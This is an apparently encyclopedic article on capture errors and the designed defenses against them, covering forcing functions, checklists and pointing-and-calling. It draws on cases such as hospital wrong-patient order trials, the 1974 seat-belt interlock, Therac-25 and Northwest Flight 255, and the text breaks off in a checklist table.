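# Forcing functions, checklists and pointing-and-calling as defenses against capture errors

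## Capture errors and the points where they can be stopped

A capture error is a slip in which a well-practised routine replaces the action a person intended, usually because the two begin in the same way. *Categorization of Action Slips* (Norman, 1981) takes its classic example from William James, who in 1890 described absent-minded people going to the bedroom to dress for dinner, taking off one garment after another and finally getting into bed. Such errors are common and mostly harmless at home, but they can be fatal in a cockpit or a railway cab. Engineers and operators have built three main defenses against them. Forcing functions are constraints that block further work until a required condition is met. Checklists prompt people as they move from one phase of work to the next. Pointing and calling, a practice from the Japanese railways, has workers point at an object and say its name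 or state aloud before they act. A newer question is whether such checks would also help AI agents, which are AI models that use software tools to carry out tasks with many steps.

### Slips, lapses and mistakes

Psychologists who study error often distinguish slips, in which a person's action departs from a correct intention, from mistakes, in which the action goes as intended but the intention or plan is wrong. Norman (1980), in *Errors in Human Performance*, counts errors up to the point when the intention forms as mistakes and errors in carrying it out as slips. Reason (2008), in *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, adds the lapse, in which the person forgets all or part of the intention before the time comes to act. In his medical examples, a physician who writes 5 milligrams instead of 0.5 has made a slip, a nurse who delivers a dose late has had a lapse, and a physician who adjusts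 a dose with the wrong formula has made a mistake.

Researchers draw the lines between types of error differently. Norman counts forgetting an intention as a kind of slip, while Reason would call it a lapse. Other schemes use still other divisions, and the notes to O'Reilly's *Universal Principles of Design* recommend Reason's *Human Error* (1990) as a review of them.

A capture error can occur when someone who drives to an office five days a week sets out for a shop on Saturday along a route that starts the same way.

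| Step | Weekday routine: the office | Saturday plan: the shop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Back out of the drive | Back out of the drive |
| 2 | Turn left onto the main road | Turn left onto the main road |
| 3 | Drive to the traffic lights | Drive to the traffic lights |
| 4 (branch point) | Turn right | Go straight on |
| 5 | Park at the office | Park at the shop |

The driver turns right. Nothing had gone wrong before the lights, and an observer could not have told which trip the car was on. The error occurs entirely at step 4, the branch point, where the intended sequence diverges from the familiar one. Norman describes his own example, a trip from the university to a fish store along a road almost identical to his way home. He has to set up the detour as an exception that takes effect at one critical place on the usual route. If the exception is not active enough when he gets there, he misses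 the detour and drives home without buying fish.

In this account, a capture error is partly a lapse, because the old routine can take over only when the new intention fades at the wrong moment. This overlap fits Norman's view that most slips have several causes.

Reason calls capture errors strong habit intrusions and estimates that they make up about 40 per cent of absent-minded slips. This figure is best treated as rough. Norman examined about 1,000 incidents, 200 of them from his own collection, but declined to give percentages because observers choose what they write down and miss the rest.

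Reason also describes a real case much like that of the Saturday driver. In the summer of 1982, a bus driver in Wales drove a double-decker along a country route where he normally drove a single-decker. A low railway bridge sheared off the top deck, killing six people. "It was not in my mind that I was driving a double-decker bus," he told the inquest. The causes of most accidents are less clear. Reason lists the 1977 runway collision of two airliners at Tenerife among the disasters in which strong habit played a part. But Norman, working from a report by the American pilots' union, counted ten contributing factors, including fog, long duty hours and confused radio exchanges, and held no single one responsible.

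### Why the familiar routine wins

In *Attention to Action*, Norman and Shallice (1980) proposed that stored routines, which they call schemas, compete to control action. Driving involves many schemas, such as steering, braking and the turn at the lights. Each has an activation value, some of which comes from the larger routine it belongs to and some from how well the surroundings match its trigger conditions. Schemas that need the same limbs or mental processes inhibit one another, and a schema runs when its activation passes a threshold. Norman and Shallice call this competition contention scheduling, and for routine work it needs no deliberate attention. Once running, a schema continues, even if its activation drops, until it reaches its goal, something blocks it or the person actively switches it off. That would explain why a driver who has taken the wrong turn may get as far as the office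 car park.

A supervisory attentional system oversees this competition. People need it for planning, troubleshooting, new or badly learned sequences, dangerous or difficult acts, and overcoming strong habits. It can influence the choice of action only by raising or lowering the activation of individual schemas, after which the competition runs as before. On Saturday the lights, the lane and the junction all match the trigger conditions for the right turn, and hundreds of weekday trips have strengthened that match. The schema for going straight on is much weaker, so it needs a boost when the car reaches the lights. If the driver is thinking about a phone call, that boost does not come. Norman and Shallice describe a similar failure, in which a person decides to leave out one step of a habitual sequence but performs it anyway during a brief lapse of attention. For example, one of them had resolved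 to take no more bites of a very rich cake but ate it anyway.

Norman and Shallice built their model to explain everyday experience as much as laboratory results, and they left several of its parts open. Some findings fit it well. When experimenters interrupt a movement with a signal that requires a second response, people answer more slowly at the start or end of the movement than in the middle, as expected if attention matters mostly when actions begin and stop. Patients with frontal lobe damage, whose troubles resemble those that a weakened supervisory system should cause, tend to keep sorting cards by an old rule after the experimenter has told them it is wrong. Neither result comes from a test of capture errors at work, but railway researchers have found the model usable. *Tasks for Estimating Human Error Tendency* (Shigemori, Inoue and Sawa, 2006) classifies the errors behind serious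 railway accidents by combining a shortage of attention with a failure to activate the right schema, and one type of failure is activating a habitual but incorrect schema.

### Why "be more careful" is a weak remedy

On this account, the usual response to a capture error, telling the person to pay attention, is unlikely to help because the error happens when attention is elsewhere. A resolution to be careful is another intention that has to be active at the lights, where the intention to go straight on failed.

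The driver also could not simply watch every step of every trip, because deliberate control is slow and handles one thing at a time. Norman and Shallice point out that using it on a practised task makes the performance less smooth. It can also cause errors. Reason describes people who, after an interruption, stop in the middle of a routine to check where they are, then repeat a step if they underestimate their progress or skip one if they overestimate it. He regards absent-mindedness as the penalty for skill, so experienced people are not exempt.

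Reason reports British studies of trains that ran past red signals, which found that a very large share of the cases involved a relatively small number of signals. He attributes this to signals that were badly sited or hard to see. If careless drivers were the main problem, we would expect the same drivers to recur across different signals. Norman draws the general lesson for information systems that human error is at least as predictable as noise in the equipment, so designers should find the features of the system that led to it and change them.

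Vigilance still has value. Reason expects people in dangerous trades to be especially alert in circumstances known to provoke error. These include a change of goal that requires a departure from routine, as with the Saturday driver, and a change in local conditions that requires a change to a familiar sequence, as on the Welsh bus. A warning that identifies the junction is more useful than a general warning to take care, and is close to a designed defense.

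### Three places where a defense can act

Capture errors happen at predictable points, so a designer can put help there. In 1980, Norman recommended that designers "design around error points", using functions that block a response and functions that cue one. Blocking, cueing and the supervisory system give three places to intervene at the Saturday driver's junction.

A defense can block the wrong action even after the wrong schema has taken over, and without relying on the driver's attention. A locked gate across the right turn stops the car whatever the driver is thinking about. What to block depends on how far the two routines overlap. Wan and Bolton (2021), in *A Taxonomy of Forcing Functions for Addressing Human Errors in Human-machine Interaction*, compare the actions in the intended activity with those in the intruding one. If the intruding activity contains actions of its own, blocking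 only those is enough. For the driver, these are the right turn and whatever follows it, since a barrier on the shared stretch of road would block both trips. If every intruding action also belongs to the intended activity, the device has to enforce the right order instead. Engineers distinguish interlocks, lock-ins and lockouts by what they constrain. Norman warns that a machine that merely stops gives the user few clues about what to do next, so a block needs a cue beside it.

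The second place to stop a capture error is the transition point, shortly before the routines diverge. A prompt there strengthens the right schema before the schemas compete, as when a passenger says "shop today" while the car is nearing the lights. Norman observed people using an office copier that gave no such prompt. Users often left their budget card in the slot, and some left the original on the glass, because they already had their copies and nothing in the machine's operation depended on those last steps, so they had to remember them unaided. He found the same problem in a list of naval pilots' errors, which included taking off with the flaps at the wrong setting. An activated intention fades or suffers interference while the person thinks about other things, so a note on the breakfast table comes too early for a junction twenty minutes away.

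Finally, a defense can direct attention to the object just before the act, as when the driver points at the lane sign and says "straight on for the shop". Shinohara, Naito, Matsui and colleagues (2013), in *The effects of "finger pointing and calling" on cognitive control processes*, explain the Japanese practice with Norman and Shallice's model. Pointing fixes visual attention on the target, and calling helps the supervisory system bring up the right rule. In their experiment, the practice made responses faster when the rule kept changing. Unlike a gate or a passenger, this defense depends on the driver to start it.

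A designer can sometimes avoid the problem earlier. O'Reilly's *Well-known User-Interface Design Rules* summarises one of Norman's rules for computer interfaces as avoiding command sequences that overlap. Similarly, a driver who leaves home by a different road on Saturdays never reaches the lights. A software designer may be able to choose different commands, but a pilot has to use the existing runway.

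### Wrong plans pass the check

All three defenses are aimed at slips. If the driver wrongly believes that the shop is next to the office, the passenger can say "shop today" and the driver will agree and still turn right. Pointing and calling doesn't help either, because the driver will point at the sign and say "right for the shop", attentively and sincerely. In Norman's account, people catch their own slips by noticing a discrepancy between what they intended and what they did, but here the act matches the intention and the intention itself is wrong. Mistakes usually come to light only afterwards, through their consequences, which is why UXmatters' *Designing with the Mind in Mind* (2020) describes them as detectable only with feedback.

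The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant shows how a check could fail even when done correctly. A relief valve had stuck open, but the control panel showed it as closed because the indicator registered the signal sent to the valve rather than the valve's actual position. Norman reports that the operators believed the valve was shut. An operator who had pointed at the indicator and called out "closed" would have read it correctly and might have become more confident in a false belief. Similarly, when the physician with the wrong formula orders a dose, a nurse can read it back and the physician can confirm it, and the patient still receives the wrong amount.

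Blocking devices are a partial exception, because some of them check a physical condition rather than the person's intention. A bar hung across the road at the height of the Welsh bridge would have stopped both a driver who had forgotten which bus he was in and one who thought the bridge was high enough. But such a bar works only if someone foresees the collision and can state the condition as a height. No such measurement exists at the Saturday driver's junction, where a gate across the right turn would stop both a driver going to the office by habit and one who really needed something there.

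## Interlocks, lockouts and other forcing functions

A forcing function needs a condition that a machine can test. The Saturday driver's junction has no such condition, but kitchens, banks and stairwells often do. Norman's *The Design of Everyday Things* (2013) gives the example of a car that will not start until the driver produces a key, card or phone that signifies permission to use it. Norman treats forcing functions as the extreme form of constraint and adds that not every situation allows one.

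### How the three kinds work

Norman takes three kinds of forcing function from safety engineering. An interlock makes steps happen in the right order. A lock-in prevents anyone from ending an operation too early, and a lockout keeps people out of a dangerous place or prevents a dangerous action. In each case, some event triggers the device, and the block lasts until something releases it.

| Device | Kind | Trigger | Condition tested | What it blocks | Release |
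|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microwave oven door | Interlock | Someone opens the door or presses start | Is the door shut? | Power to the oven | Shutting the door |
| Cash machine | Interlock | A customer asks for money | Has the customer taken the card? | The cash | Taking the card |
| Exit prompt in a computer program | Lock-in | The user tries to close the program | Is there unsaved work? | Closing the program | Saving, or choosing not to save |
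| Pin in a fire extinguisher | Lockout | Someone squeezes the handle | Is the pin out? | The discharge | Pulling the pin |
| Gate on a fire stair | Lockout | Someone running down reaches the ground floor | None; the gate is always there | The way to the basement | Pushing the gate open |

A cook can open the oven door at any moment, and the interlock turns the power off as the door opens. The safe order is power off, then door open, and the interlock preserves it by doing the first step itself. The interlock on an automatic gearbox instead requires the driver to do the missing step, by keeping the lever in Park until the driver presses the brake pedal. The oven's approach is less obstructive, but it is possible only where the machine can safely do the forgotten step without the user.

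Customers left their cards in cash machines so often that many machines now hold back the money until the customer has taken the card. As at Norman's office copier, the cause is that people feel finished once they have what they came for. A customer can still leave without the cash, but Norman thinks this is less likely because people seldom forget the thing they came to get.

A lock-in acts at the end of a task. When someone tries to close a program with unsaved work, a prompt keeps the program open until they save or choose not to. The software can detect unsaved work but not whether the user wants to keep it, so it leaves the decision to them. Norman no longer saves before he exits because he relies on the prompt to remind him. That habit would lose his work in a program that closed without a prompt.

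The gate on the fire stair guards against something close to a capture error. People escaping a fire tend to keep running down past the ground floor and into the basement, where the fire may trap them. Going down is the right action until they reach the ground floor, but without the gate, nothing in the stairs marks that point. Norman admires the gate as a light barrier that makes people realize they are leaving the ground floor but isn't enough of an obstacle on ordinary days for anyone to prop it open.

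### Mistake-proofing in factories

Manufacturers developed the same idea under the Japanese name poka-yoke (mistake-proofing), a milder term that replaced the earlier baka-yoke (fool-proofing). Shigeo Shingo formalized the method as part of the Toyota Production System and applied it to industrial processes in the 1960s. He assumed that workers would make errors and wanted to prevent defects, by which he meant errors that reached the customer.

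In one of Shingo's cases, workers assembling a small switch often forgot to put a spring under one of its buttons. He split the job into two steps. The worker first put the two springs in a holder, then moved them into the switch. A spring left in the holder showed that the switch was incomplete.

This arrangement does not block the worker, so poka-yoke is a broader idea than the forcing function. Shingo distinguished a warning poka-yoke, which alerts the operator, from a control poka-yoke, which prevents the error. He also sorted the devices by what they detect. The contact method tests a physical attribute of the product, such as its shape or size. The fixed-value method raises an alert if the worker has not made a certain number of movements, and the motion-step method checks whether the prescribed steps have taken place.

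These methods would not catch capture errors equally well. A worker who slips into the routine for yesterday's model may make the right number of movements, so a counter would not detect the error. A check on the steps could catch it at the branch point, while a check on the product's shape could catch it only afterwards, though that may be soon enough if the part has not left the bench.

### Choosing the least restrictive block

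Wan and Bolton offer a method for making such choices. They call a device that makes an action impossible a hard forcing function. Signs, displays, training and rules are soft forcing functions, because they leave every action possible and are meant to change what the person notices or believes. Among hard forcing functions, they rank interlocks as the most restrictive, followed by lock-ins and then lockouts. Unlike Norman, they use "lock-in" to mean a device that permits only the actions belonging to the correct task, in any order.

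Wan and Bolton choose between forcing functions by comparing the actions in the correct activity, *A*, with those in the intruding one, *B*. If every action in *B* is also in *A* (*B* ⊆ *A*), only an interlock will work. Otherwise, a lockout on the actions found only in *B* is enough. When the two activities share no actions, Wan and Bolton generally prefer the lockout because it is no harder to build than the others and restricts people least.

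They handle a skipped step by treating whatever comes after it as the action to block. This fails when the skipped step is the last one, because nothing follows it. In that case they suggest reordering the task so that it ends with its main goal, as the makers of cash machines did. They treat an unwanted restart the same way as a skipped step. They give no rule for delays, and it is hard to see how a block could make anyone act sooner.

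Wan and Bolton tried the method on two poka-yoke cases from Shingo's work. In one, workers putting a screw into each device on a conveyor sometimes missed a device. The intruding activity was the same job on the next device, so *A* and *B* were identical and the method called for an interlock. The factory had installed one, which stopped the conveyor if the worker had not picked up a screw. In the other case, workers sometimes took parts from the wrong box. Here the sets did not overlap, so the method called for a lockout. The factory had fitted the boxes with automatic lids that opened only on the boxes named on the current specification chart.

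The method's agreement with known answers in two cases is modest support for it. The agreement shows that the method gives sensible advice, but neither case includes a count of errors before and after. The method also needs an accurate model of the task and exact knowledge of the error, and Wan and Bolton concede that engineers may often have neither. Both factory devices also have gaps. A worker can satisfy the conveyor's check by picking up a screw and putting it down again, and loading the wrong chart opens the wrong boxes.

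The least restrictive block is preferable because people sometimes rescue a system by doing something its designers never foresaw. Wan and Bolton measure this lost flexibility roughly, by counting the actions a device leaves open. This count can mislead when one action matters far more than the rest. A lockout on a single drug can harm a patient who needs it that day, while an interlock that fixes the order of twenty trivial steps may do very little harm.

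### Three tests against wrong-patient orders

Hospitals have run the most informative experiments on forcing functions, because clinicians now enter most orders for drugs and tests into a computer. The software can block some clinicians and not others, and it records what they do next. A common error is placing an order in the wrong patient's record.

Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues (2013), in *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders*, first developed a way to count these errors. Their measure, retract-and-reorder, counts cases in which a clinician places an order, withdraws it within ten minutes and then, within another ten, enters it for a different patient (Columbia University, *Our Impact*). When researchers telephoned clinicians about such events, 170 of 223 (76 per cent) proved to be real wrong-patient orders. By this measure, clinicians in four hospitals placed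 5,246 orders on the wrong patients in 2009, about 58 in every 100,000 orders. Voluntary reports had suggested about nine a year for an average hospital.

The team then ran a randomized trial from December 2010 to June 2011, with 4,028 clinicians and 901,776 ordering sessions. One group saw an alert with the patient's name, sex and age, and had to click once to continue. Another group could not reach the order screen until they had typed the patient's initials, sex and age. A control group ordered as before. The click reduced the odds of a retract-and-reorder event by 16 per cent (odds ratio 0.84, 95% confidence interval 0.72 to 0.98). Typing the patient's details reduced them by about 40 per cent (odds ratio 0.60, 95% confidence interval 0.50 to 0.71).

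Both devices block the order screen, so the difference is what the clinician must do to release it. A click can become part of the ordering routine, and people stop attending to warnings they see often. Typing initials probably works better because the clinician has to call a particular patient to mind, and the entry will not match if a different patient's record is open. Even so, about three in five of the errors still happened, since an odds ratio is close to a ratio of rates when events are this rare. Software can make a clinician enter a patient's details but cannot test which patient the clinician has in mind, so someone who copies the details from the screen passes without thinking of any patient.

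A later project used the same kind of re-entry in a single emergency department. *Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* (2016) reports a 35 per cent fall in wrong-patient orders over eight weeks. Re-entry added 6.2 seconds to each session at first, close to the 6.6 seconds in the trial, but clinicians who knew the system well needed only about four.

Green, Hripcsak and colleagues (2015), in *Intercepting Wrong-Patient Orders in a Computerized Provider Order Entry System*, tested a forced pause. In five emergency departments in New York, a window opened at the start of each ordering session and asked the clinician to confirm the patient's identity, but did not allow confirmation until 2.5 seconds had passed. The researchers compared error rates before and after the change, with hospital inpatients as a parallel control, but did not randomize. Wrong-patient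 orders fell immediately by 30 per cent, from 2.0 to 1.4 per 1,000 orders according to NEJM Journal Watch. Two years later the rate was still 24.8 per cent below its starting level, so most of the improvement lasted even after clinicians had become used to the window.

The pause added only about two minutes to a clinician's shift, but preventing one retract-and-reorder event took 1.5 hours of physician time in total. Clinicians kept the window open for 4.2 seconds on average, which works out to roughly 1,300 windows for each event prevented.

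It is hard to say whether this trade-off is worthwhile. The Hospitalist points out that the measure captures only wrong-patient orders that someone noticed and corrected. Those are the errors least likely to hurt anyone. The main benefit of a pause or a re-entry box would be preventing the errors that nobody would have caught, and the trials have to assume that these fall in proportion to the corrected ones.

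There is also evidence that a cue can work as well as a block. *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record* examined more than 2.5 million orders for 71,851 patients and found fewer wrong-patient orders when the record displayed the patient's photograph. Rzewnicki, Kanvinde and colleagues (2024), in *Association of patient photographs and reduced retract-and-reorder events*, found 40 per cent lower odds of a retract-and-reorder event in a children's hospital system when the record had a photograph. That is about the size of the effect of re-entry, and photographs take none of the clinician's time. Both studies are observational, however, and patients with photographs may differ in other ways from those without, so the evidence for re-entry is stronger.

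### A block that delayed treatment

Doctors call a computer block a hard stop if the user cannot pass it, or can pass it only with outside permission. A soft stop is a warning that the user can dismiss. Brian Strom's group at the University of Pennsylvania tested a near-hard stop in a trial published in 2010, which Strom and Schinnar (2011) describe in *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects*. The trial aimed to keep clinicians from prescribing warfarin, which prevents blood clots, together with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, because patients who take both are much more likely to bleed. Pharmacists already telephoned clinicians who ordered both drugs, but some clinicians kept prescribing them together.

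The trial randomly assigned nearly 2,000 clinicians, most of them resident physicians, to the new block or to the usual telephone call. In the block group, ordering the second drug opened a window warning that the combination was "completely prohibited except in cases of urgent need" for the antibiotic. Clinicians could override the block by calling the pharmacy or by entering that the antibiotic was meant to prevent one particular kind of pneumonia. The researchers counted a success when the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes.

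By that standard, the block worked extremely well. Clinicians gave up the order after 111 of 194 alerts (57 per cent), compared with 20 of 148 (13.5 per cent) in the control group. The effect was strongest in the first three months and then declined steadily, but the groups still differed at the end.

Then the hospital's ethics board stopped the trial because four patients in the block group had received drugs late or not at all. One got the antibiotic three days late, and another, who was critically ill, never got it as a preventive. The other two got warfarin one and three days late. Penn Medicine says none of the four was harmed. The board's members had earlier been so sure the block would help that they asked whether it was ethical to withhold it from the control group.

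Only 52 patients in the block group had orders that set off the alert, so four delays amount to about one in thirteen. The block may also have prevented some bleeds, but the number is unknown, and Strom and Schinnar say they cannot tell whether the harm outweighs the benefit. The trial's definition of success also hid the problem, because it counted a clinician who gave up a drug the patient needed as having responded correctly. The researchers discovered the harm only because they also checked every month for delayed and discontinued treatment.

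The window allowed for only a few reasons for an exception, which was part of the problem. Designers outside medicine make the same error, sometimes with far worse results. A 2013 fire at the Kiss nightclub in Santa Maria, Brazil, killed more than 230 people. Norman cites early reports that guards, unaware of the fire, at first kept people from leaving because customers sometimes slipped out without paying. The guards were in effect a lock-in with no provision for an emergency. Norman suggests doors that set off an alarm when opened, which would discourage customers from leaving without paying but still let everyone out.

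### Few of these errors are capture errors

The hospital trials were not designed to study capture errors, and their measures do not record why an error happened. A wrong-patient order is a slip, since the clinician meant the order for someone else. But it is usually a description-similarity slip, Norman's term for carrying out the right action on the wrong object. His example is a former student who came home from jogging and threw his sweaty shirt into the toilet instead of the laundry basket. Such slips are more likely when the two objects have more in common.

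Evidence from newborns fits this reading. Hospitals often register babies under temporary names such as Babygirl Jackson and Babygirl Jones. Adelman's group tested names built on the mother's first name, such as Wendysgirl Jackson, in a 50-bed intensive care unit. According to Columbia University, the odds of a near-miss wrong-patient order fell by 36 per cent after the change. The new names made the patients easier to tell apart without blocking any orders or changing the ordering routine.

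Some wrong-patient orders may still be capture errors. Norman's definition covers recently performed routines as well as frequent ones. A physician who has spent an hour writing orders for one patient and then gets a request about another could easily return to the first record out of habit. Emergency physicians look after several patients at once, so they have many chances to make this mistake. Nobody has measured how many wrong-patient orders arise this way.

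The orders in the drug trial are even less like capture errors, because a clinician who orders warfarin and the antibiotic together usually means to order both. The order is a mistake if the clinician does not know about the interaction, but it may be the right decision if the clinician knows and accepts the risk. Forgetting a bank card is another kind of error, a lapse at the end of a finished task.

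The numbers from these trials are therefore only a rough guide to how well a forcing function would prevent capture errors. Unlike the oven's interlock, which works whatever the cook is thinking, the hospital devices all depend to some degree on what the clinician is thinking. Results may be better with capture errors than in the drug trial, because someone who has slipped into the wrong routine had intended to do what the device steers them towards and so has no reason to resist it.

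### The seat-belt interlock of 1974

Norman observes that forcing functions can be a nuisance in normal use, so many people deliberately disable them. Trains and lawn mowers, for instance, have a dead man's switch, a spring-loaded control that the operator must hold down to keep the machine running. Some operators tied the switch down or put a weight on the pedal. Manufacturers responded with versions that require medium pressure, repeated presses or replies to questions, none of which a weight can provide.

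The best-known contest of this kind was over seat belts in American cars. Early reminder systems sounded a buzzer if the driver had not fastened the belt, and drivers silenced them by keeping the belt fastened behind the seat or tying a knot in it. In August 1973, a National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) rule took effect that required an ignition interlock in all cars of the 1974 model year. According to the National Academies' *Buckling Up* (2004), the car would start only if the driver was seated and the belts were either latched or pulled out more than four inches from their stowed position. The designers hoped this would defeat both tricks.

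The seat-belt interlock did raise belt use, at least for a time. The Truth About Cars' *1974* (2011) cites a study in which 7 per cent of drivers wore lap and shoulder belts in 1973 cars with buzzers, against 48 per cent in 1974 cars with interlocks. *Buckling Up* reports an earlier study of rental cars, in which renters used belts on 23 per cent of trips in cars without either device and significantly more often in cars with one, but with no significant difference between buzzers and interlocks. Someone who has a car for two days may have little reason to knot its belts to silence the buzzer, which would make the buzzer look more effective among renters than among owners.

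Owners hated the interlock. Only 11 to 14 per cent of Americans wore seat belts at the time, according to Marist Poll, so the device kept most drivers from driving unbelted, as they always had. The weight sensor in the passenger seat could also mistake a bag of groceries for an unbelted passenger and keep the car from starting, according to The Day's *Seat belt interlocks can increase restraint use, IIHS finds*. Drivers could press a bypass button in such cases, but it sometimes failed. In some cars the owner could disable the whole system by unplugging one connector.

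In a March 1974 notice, NHTSA estimated correct belt use in the new cars at no more than 60 per cent and expected the figure to fall as more drivers learned to disable the interlock. Later that year, Congress barred NHTSA from requiring interlocks, allowed owners and dealers to remove those already installed, and limited the warning buzzer to eight seconds. Automotive Fleet, reporting on a later NHTSA survey, noted that many of the interlocks had been disconnected. Thirty years later, the National Academies found that the prohibition was still in force, although NHTSA was by then urging manufacturers to fit reminder systems voluntarily.

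Most of these drivers had chosen not to wear their belts rather than forgotten them, and the interlock obstructed that choice several times a day. A forcing function aimed at slips has the advantage that its users already intend to do the right thing, but false alarms can undo that advantage. A driver who always wears a belt but cannot start the car because of groceries on the seat has the same reason to disconnect the interlock as a driver who never wears one.

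### Therac-25

Designers sometimes remove an interlock themselves because they believe software makes it unnecessary. They did so with the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited. Between 1985 and 1987 it gave massive overdoses to six patients, some of whom died. The standard account is Leveson and Turner's *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993).

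The machine could treat patients either with electrons directly or with X-rays, which it produced by firing a far stronger electron beam at a metal target. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path for each kind of treatment. It was dangerous for the strong beam to run without the target in place. An earlier model, the Therac-20, guarded against this with independent circuits and mechanical interlocks. The manufacturer decided not to duplicate all of them on the Therac-25 and relied on software instead.

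One of the accidents, at a clinic in Tyler, Texas, in March 1986, began with a capture error in the strict sense. The operator meant to type "e" for electrons but typed "x" for X-rays. Leveson and Turner explain that this error was common because most treatments used X-rays and she was used to typing "x". She noticed the error, moved the cursor back up and corrected the entry within seconds.

The correction set off the accident because the software could fail to register a change on the screen while the machine was adjusting its magnets, which took about eight seconds. The software moved the turntable to the electron position but left the beam at the strength for X-rays, while the screen showed the treatment the operator wanted. The machine then stopped with an obscure error number. It often halted over small faults, so the operator pressed the key to proceed, as she usually did, and the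 patient received a second dose. He died of the overdose five months later.

Her slip was harmless in itself, and she had caught it herself. A hardware interlock would have blocked the strong beam unless the target was in place, regardless of what she had typed or what the software had missed. After the accidents, a physicist found the same software fault in the older Therac-20. There it had blown fuses and tripped circuit breakers, which was a nuisance to the staff, but the hardware had kept it from overdosing anyone. The manufacturer's eventual plan for correcting the Therac-25 included independent hardware protection.

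## Checklists at transition points in the cockpit

An interlock on the Therac-25 would have had to check for only one dangerous combination. An airliner needs dozens of settings before take-off, and some of the correct values change with the weight, the weather and the runway. Manufacturers fit a warning for the worst combinations, but airlines rely mainly on the pilots to set up the aircraft and on a checklist to catch what they miss.

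### How a checklist catches a slip

A pilot working from memory has to remember which settings the aircraft needs and when to check them. For settings on a written list, the pilot only has to remember when to check. Richard Gross, writing with the editors of the Flight Safety Foundation, describes the checklist as the classic answer to crews who neglect a step because of distraction, fatigue, overload or complacency.

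Airlines divide the checklist by phase of flight and attach each part to a transition point, such as the start of taxiing. A well-chosen point comes after the pilots should have made the settings and before an error in them can hurt anyone. Flaps in the wrong position, for instance, do no harm during taxiing.

Suppose a pilot usually takes off with the flaps at 7 degrees, but today's runway requires 11. Out of habit, he moves the lever to 7. This is a capture error, and he has no reason to look at the lever again because he feels he has finished with it. A few minutes later, his colleague reads "flaps" from the checklist, and both pilots compare the indicator, which shows 7, with the 11 they had planned. In Norman's account, people catch their own slips by comparing the result with what they intended, and the checklist sets a fixed time for doing so. This check would also reveal that a pilot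 had forgotten to set the flaps, but not that he had worked out the wrong setting.

### The Boeing Model 299

Histories of aviation usually trace the cockpit checklist to a crash at Wright Field in Dayton, Ohio, on 30 October 1935. The US Army was testing the Boeing Model 299, the prototype of the B-17 bomber. The crew took off without releasing the gust lock, which holds the control surfaces still so that wind cannot damage them on the ground. The bomber climbed steeply, stalled and crashed. Major Ployer Hill, the Army pilot at the controls, and Leslie Tower, Boeing's chief test pilot, died of their injuries.

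Both men were skilled, so more training was not an obvious remedy. The Army gave its main order to a competitor but bought a few of the Boeing aircraft for further trials. The pilots who flew them wrote short checklists for the main phases of a flight.

The error was a lapse, since the crew presumably meant to release the lock. It also resembled a capture error, because pilots used to simpler aircraft could run through a familiar take-off routine that did not include this step. Every pilot who flew the type after the crash also knew about the gust lock, so the bombers' later safety record is weak evidence that the checklists worked, although it is often cited as proof.

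### Reading and doing, or doing and verifying

In a field study for NASA, Degani and Wiener (1991) compared two ways of using a checklist. With a do-list, a pilot reads each item and carries it out before moving on to the next. With challenge and response, the pilots first set up the aircraft from memory, usually in a practised sweep across the panels. One of them then reads each item aloud, and another checks the actual setting and answers.

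The two methods differ most when something interrupts the crew. If a radio call comes just after a pilot has read "flaps" from a do-list, he may resume one line too low and leave the flaps up, and no later item on the list will reveal the mistake. With challenge and response, a pilot who misses the flaps in the first sweep can still catch the omission when the list is read. If the interruption comes during the reading, skipping the line usually does no harm, because the flaps are already down.

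Unlike the do-list, challenge and response therefore gives pilots a second chance to catch an omission. Degani and Wiener call this configuration redundancy, and distinguish it from the mutual redundancy of having two pilots watch each other. Suppose pilots omit the flaps from the first sweep once in 1,000 flights and overlook a wrong setting once in 100 readings of the list. If the two failures are independent, both happen together once in 100,000 flights. But one busy spell can easily spoil both passes, which would make the combined failure more frequent.

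The do-list suits emergencies that pilots rarely practise, because it does not require them to remember the procedure. Challenge and response takes longer, and pilots who remember making a setting may answer without looking at it.

Degani and Wiener did not measure how many errors crews made with each method. A NASA psychologist testified about flight simulator studies at the public hearing on the 1987 Northwest accident. He said that crews who carried out challenge and response as prescribed tended to perform better. But disciplined crews may do better at everything, and the research was unfinished, so his testimony doesn't show that the method caused the better performance.

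### Northwest Flight 255

On the evening of 16 August 1987, a Northwest Airlines DC-9-82 took off from Detroit for Phoenix and crashed just beyond the runway. The crash killed two people on the ground and 154 of the 155 on board; the survivor was a four-year-old child. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, published its findings in *Aircraft Accident Report* (1988).

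The crew had planned to take off with the flaps at 11 degrees. Flaps are panels at the rear of the wing, and slats are similar panels at the front. Both give extra lift at low speed, and on this aircraft one lever moved them together. The flight data recorder showed that the lever stayed in the retracted position from the gate to the crash. With both retracted, the aircraft stalled at about 170 knots. The 11-degree setting would have extended the slats partway, which would have lowered the stalling speed by 40 knots, and the flaps would have lowered it by another six to eight. The left wing hit a light pole 14 seconds after lift-off. The NTSB calculated that with the slats extended, even without flaps, the aircraft would have cleared the pole by at least 400 feet.

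Northwest used a form of challenge and response. The first officer could extend the flaps from memory once the aircraft was clear of the parking ramp. The taxi checklist then began with "Flaps." The first officer had to check the lever, the indicator and the slat light before calling out the setting, and the captain had to check the indicator and repeat the setting. The captain was supposed to call for each checklist by name, and the first officer to prompt him if he didn't.

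#### What displaced the taxi checklist

Shortly before the flight left the gate, the tower had switched the direction of traffic because the wind was changing, so the crew's take-off figures were for runways they would no longer use. First officers normally extended the flaps as the aircraft began to taxi, but at that moment this one had to listen to a new recorded weather and runway bulletin and write down the details. The captain then asked whether they could use the new runway, the shortest of the three available, and the first officer looked up the weight limit in a manual. Meanwhile the captain missed a turn, and a controller had to give them another route.

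By the time they had dealt with all this, the aircraft was well past the place where crews usually finished the taxi checklist. The cockpit voice recorder had picked up two remarks about take-off speeds and trim, both items on that list, but nobody called for the list or read out "flaps". The NTSB thought the pilots were either preparing to start the list or updating one they believed they had finished. In the second case, they had overestimated their progress, as Reason's absent-minded people do after an interruption.

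The other checklists were easier to remember because events in the flight marked when to start them, as the NTSB pointed out.

| Checklist | Event that marks its start | What the crew did |
|---|---|---|
| Before start | The cabin door closes | The first officer read the first item, the captain then said to do the checklist, and the first officer announced its completion |
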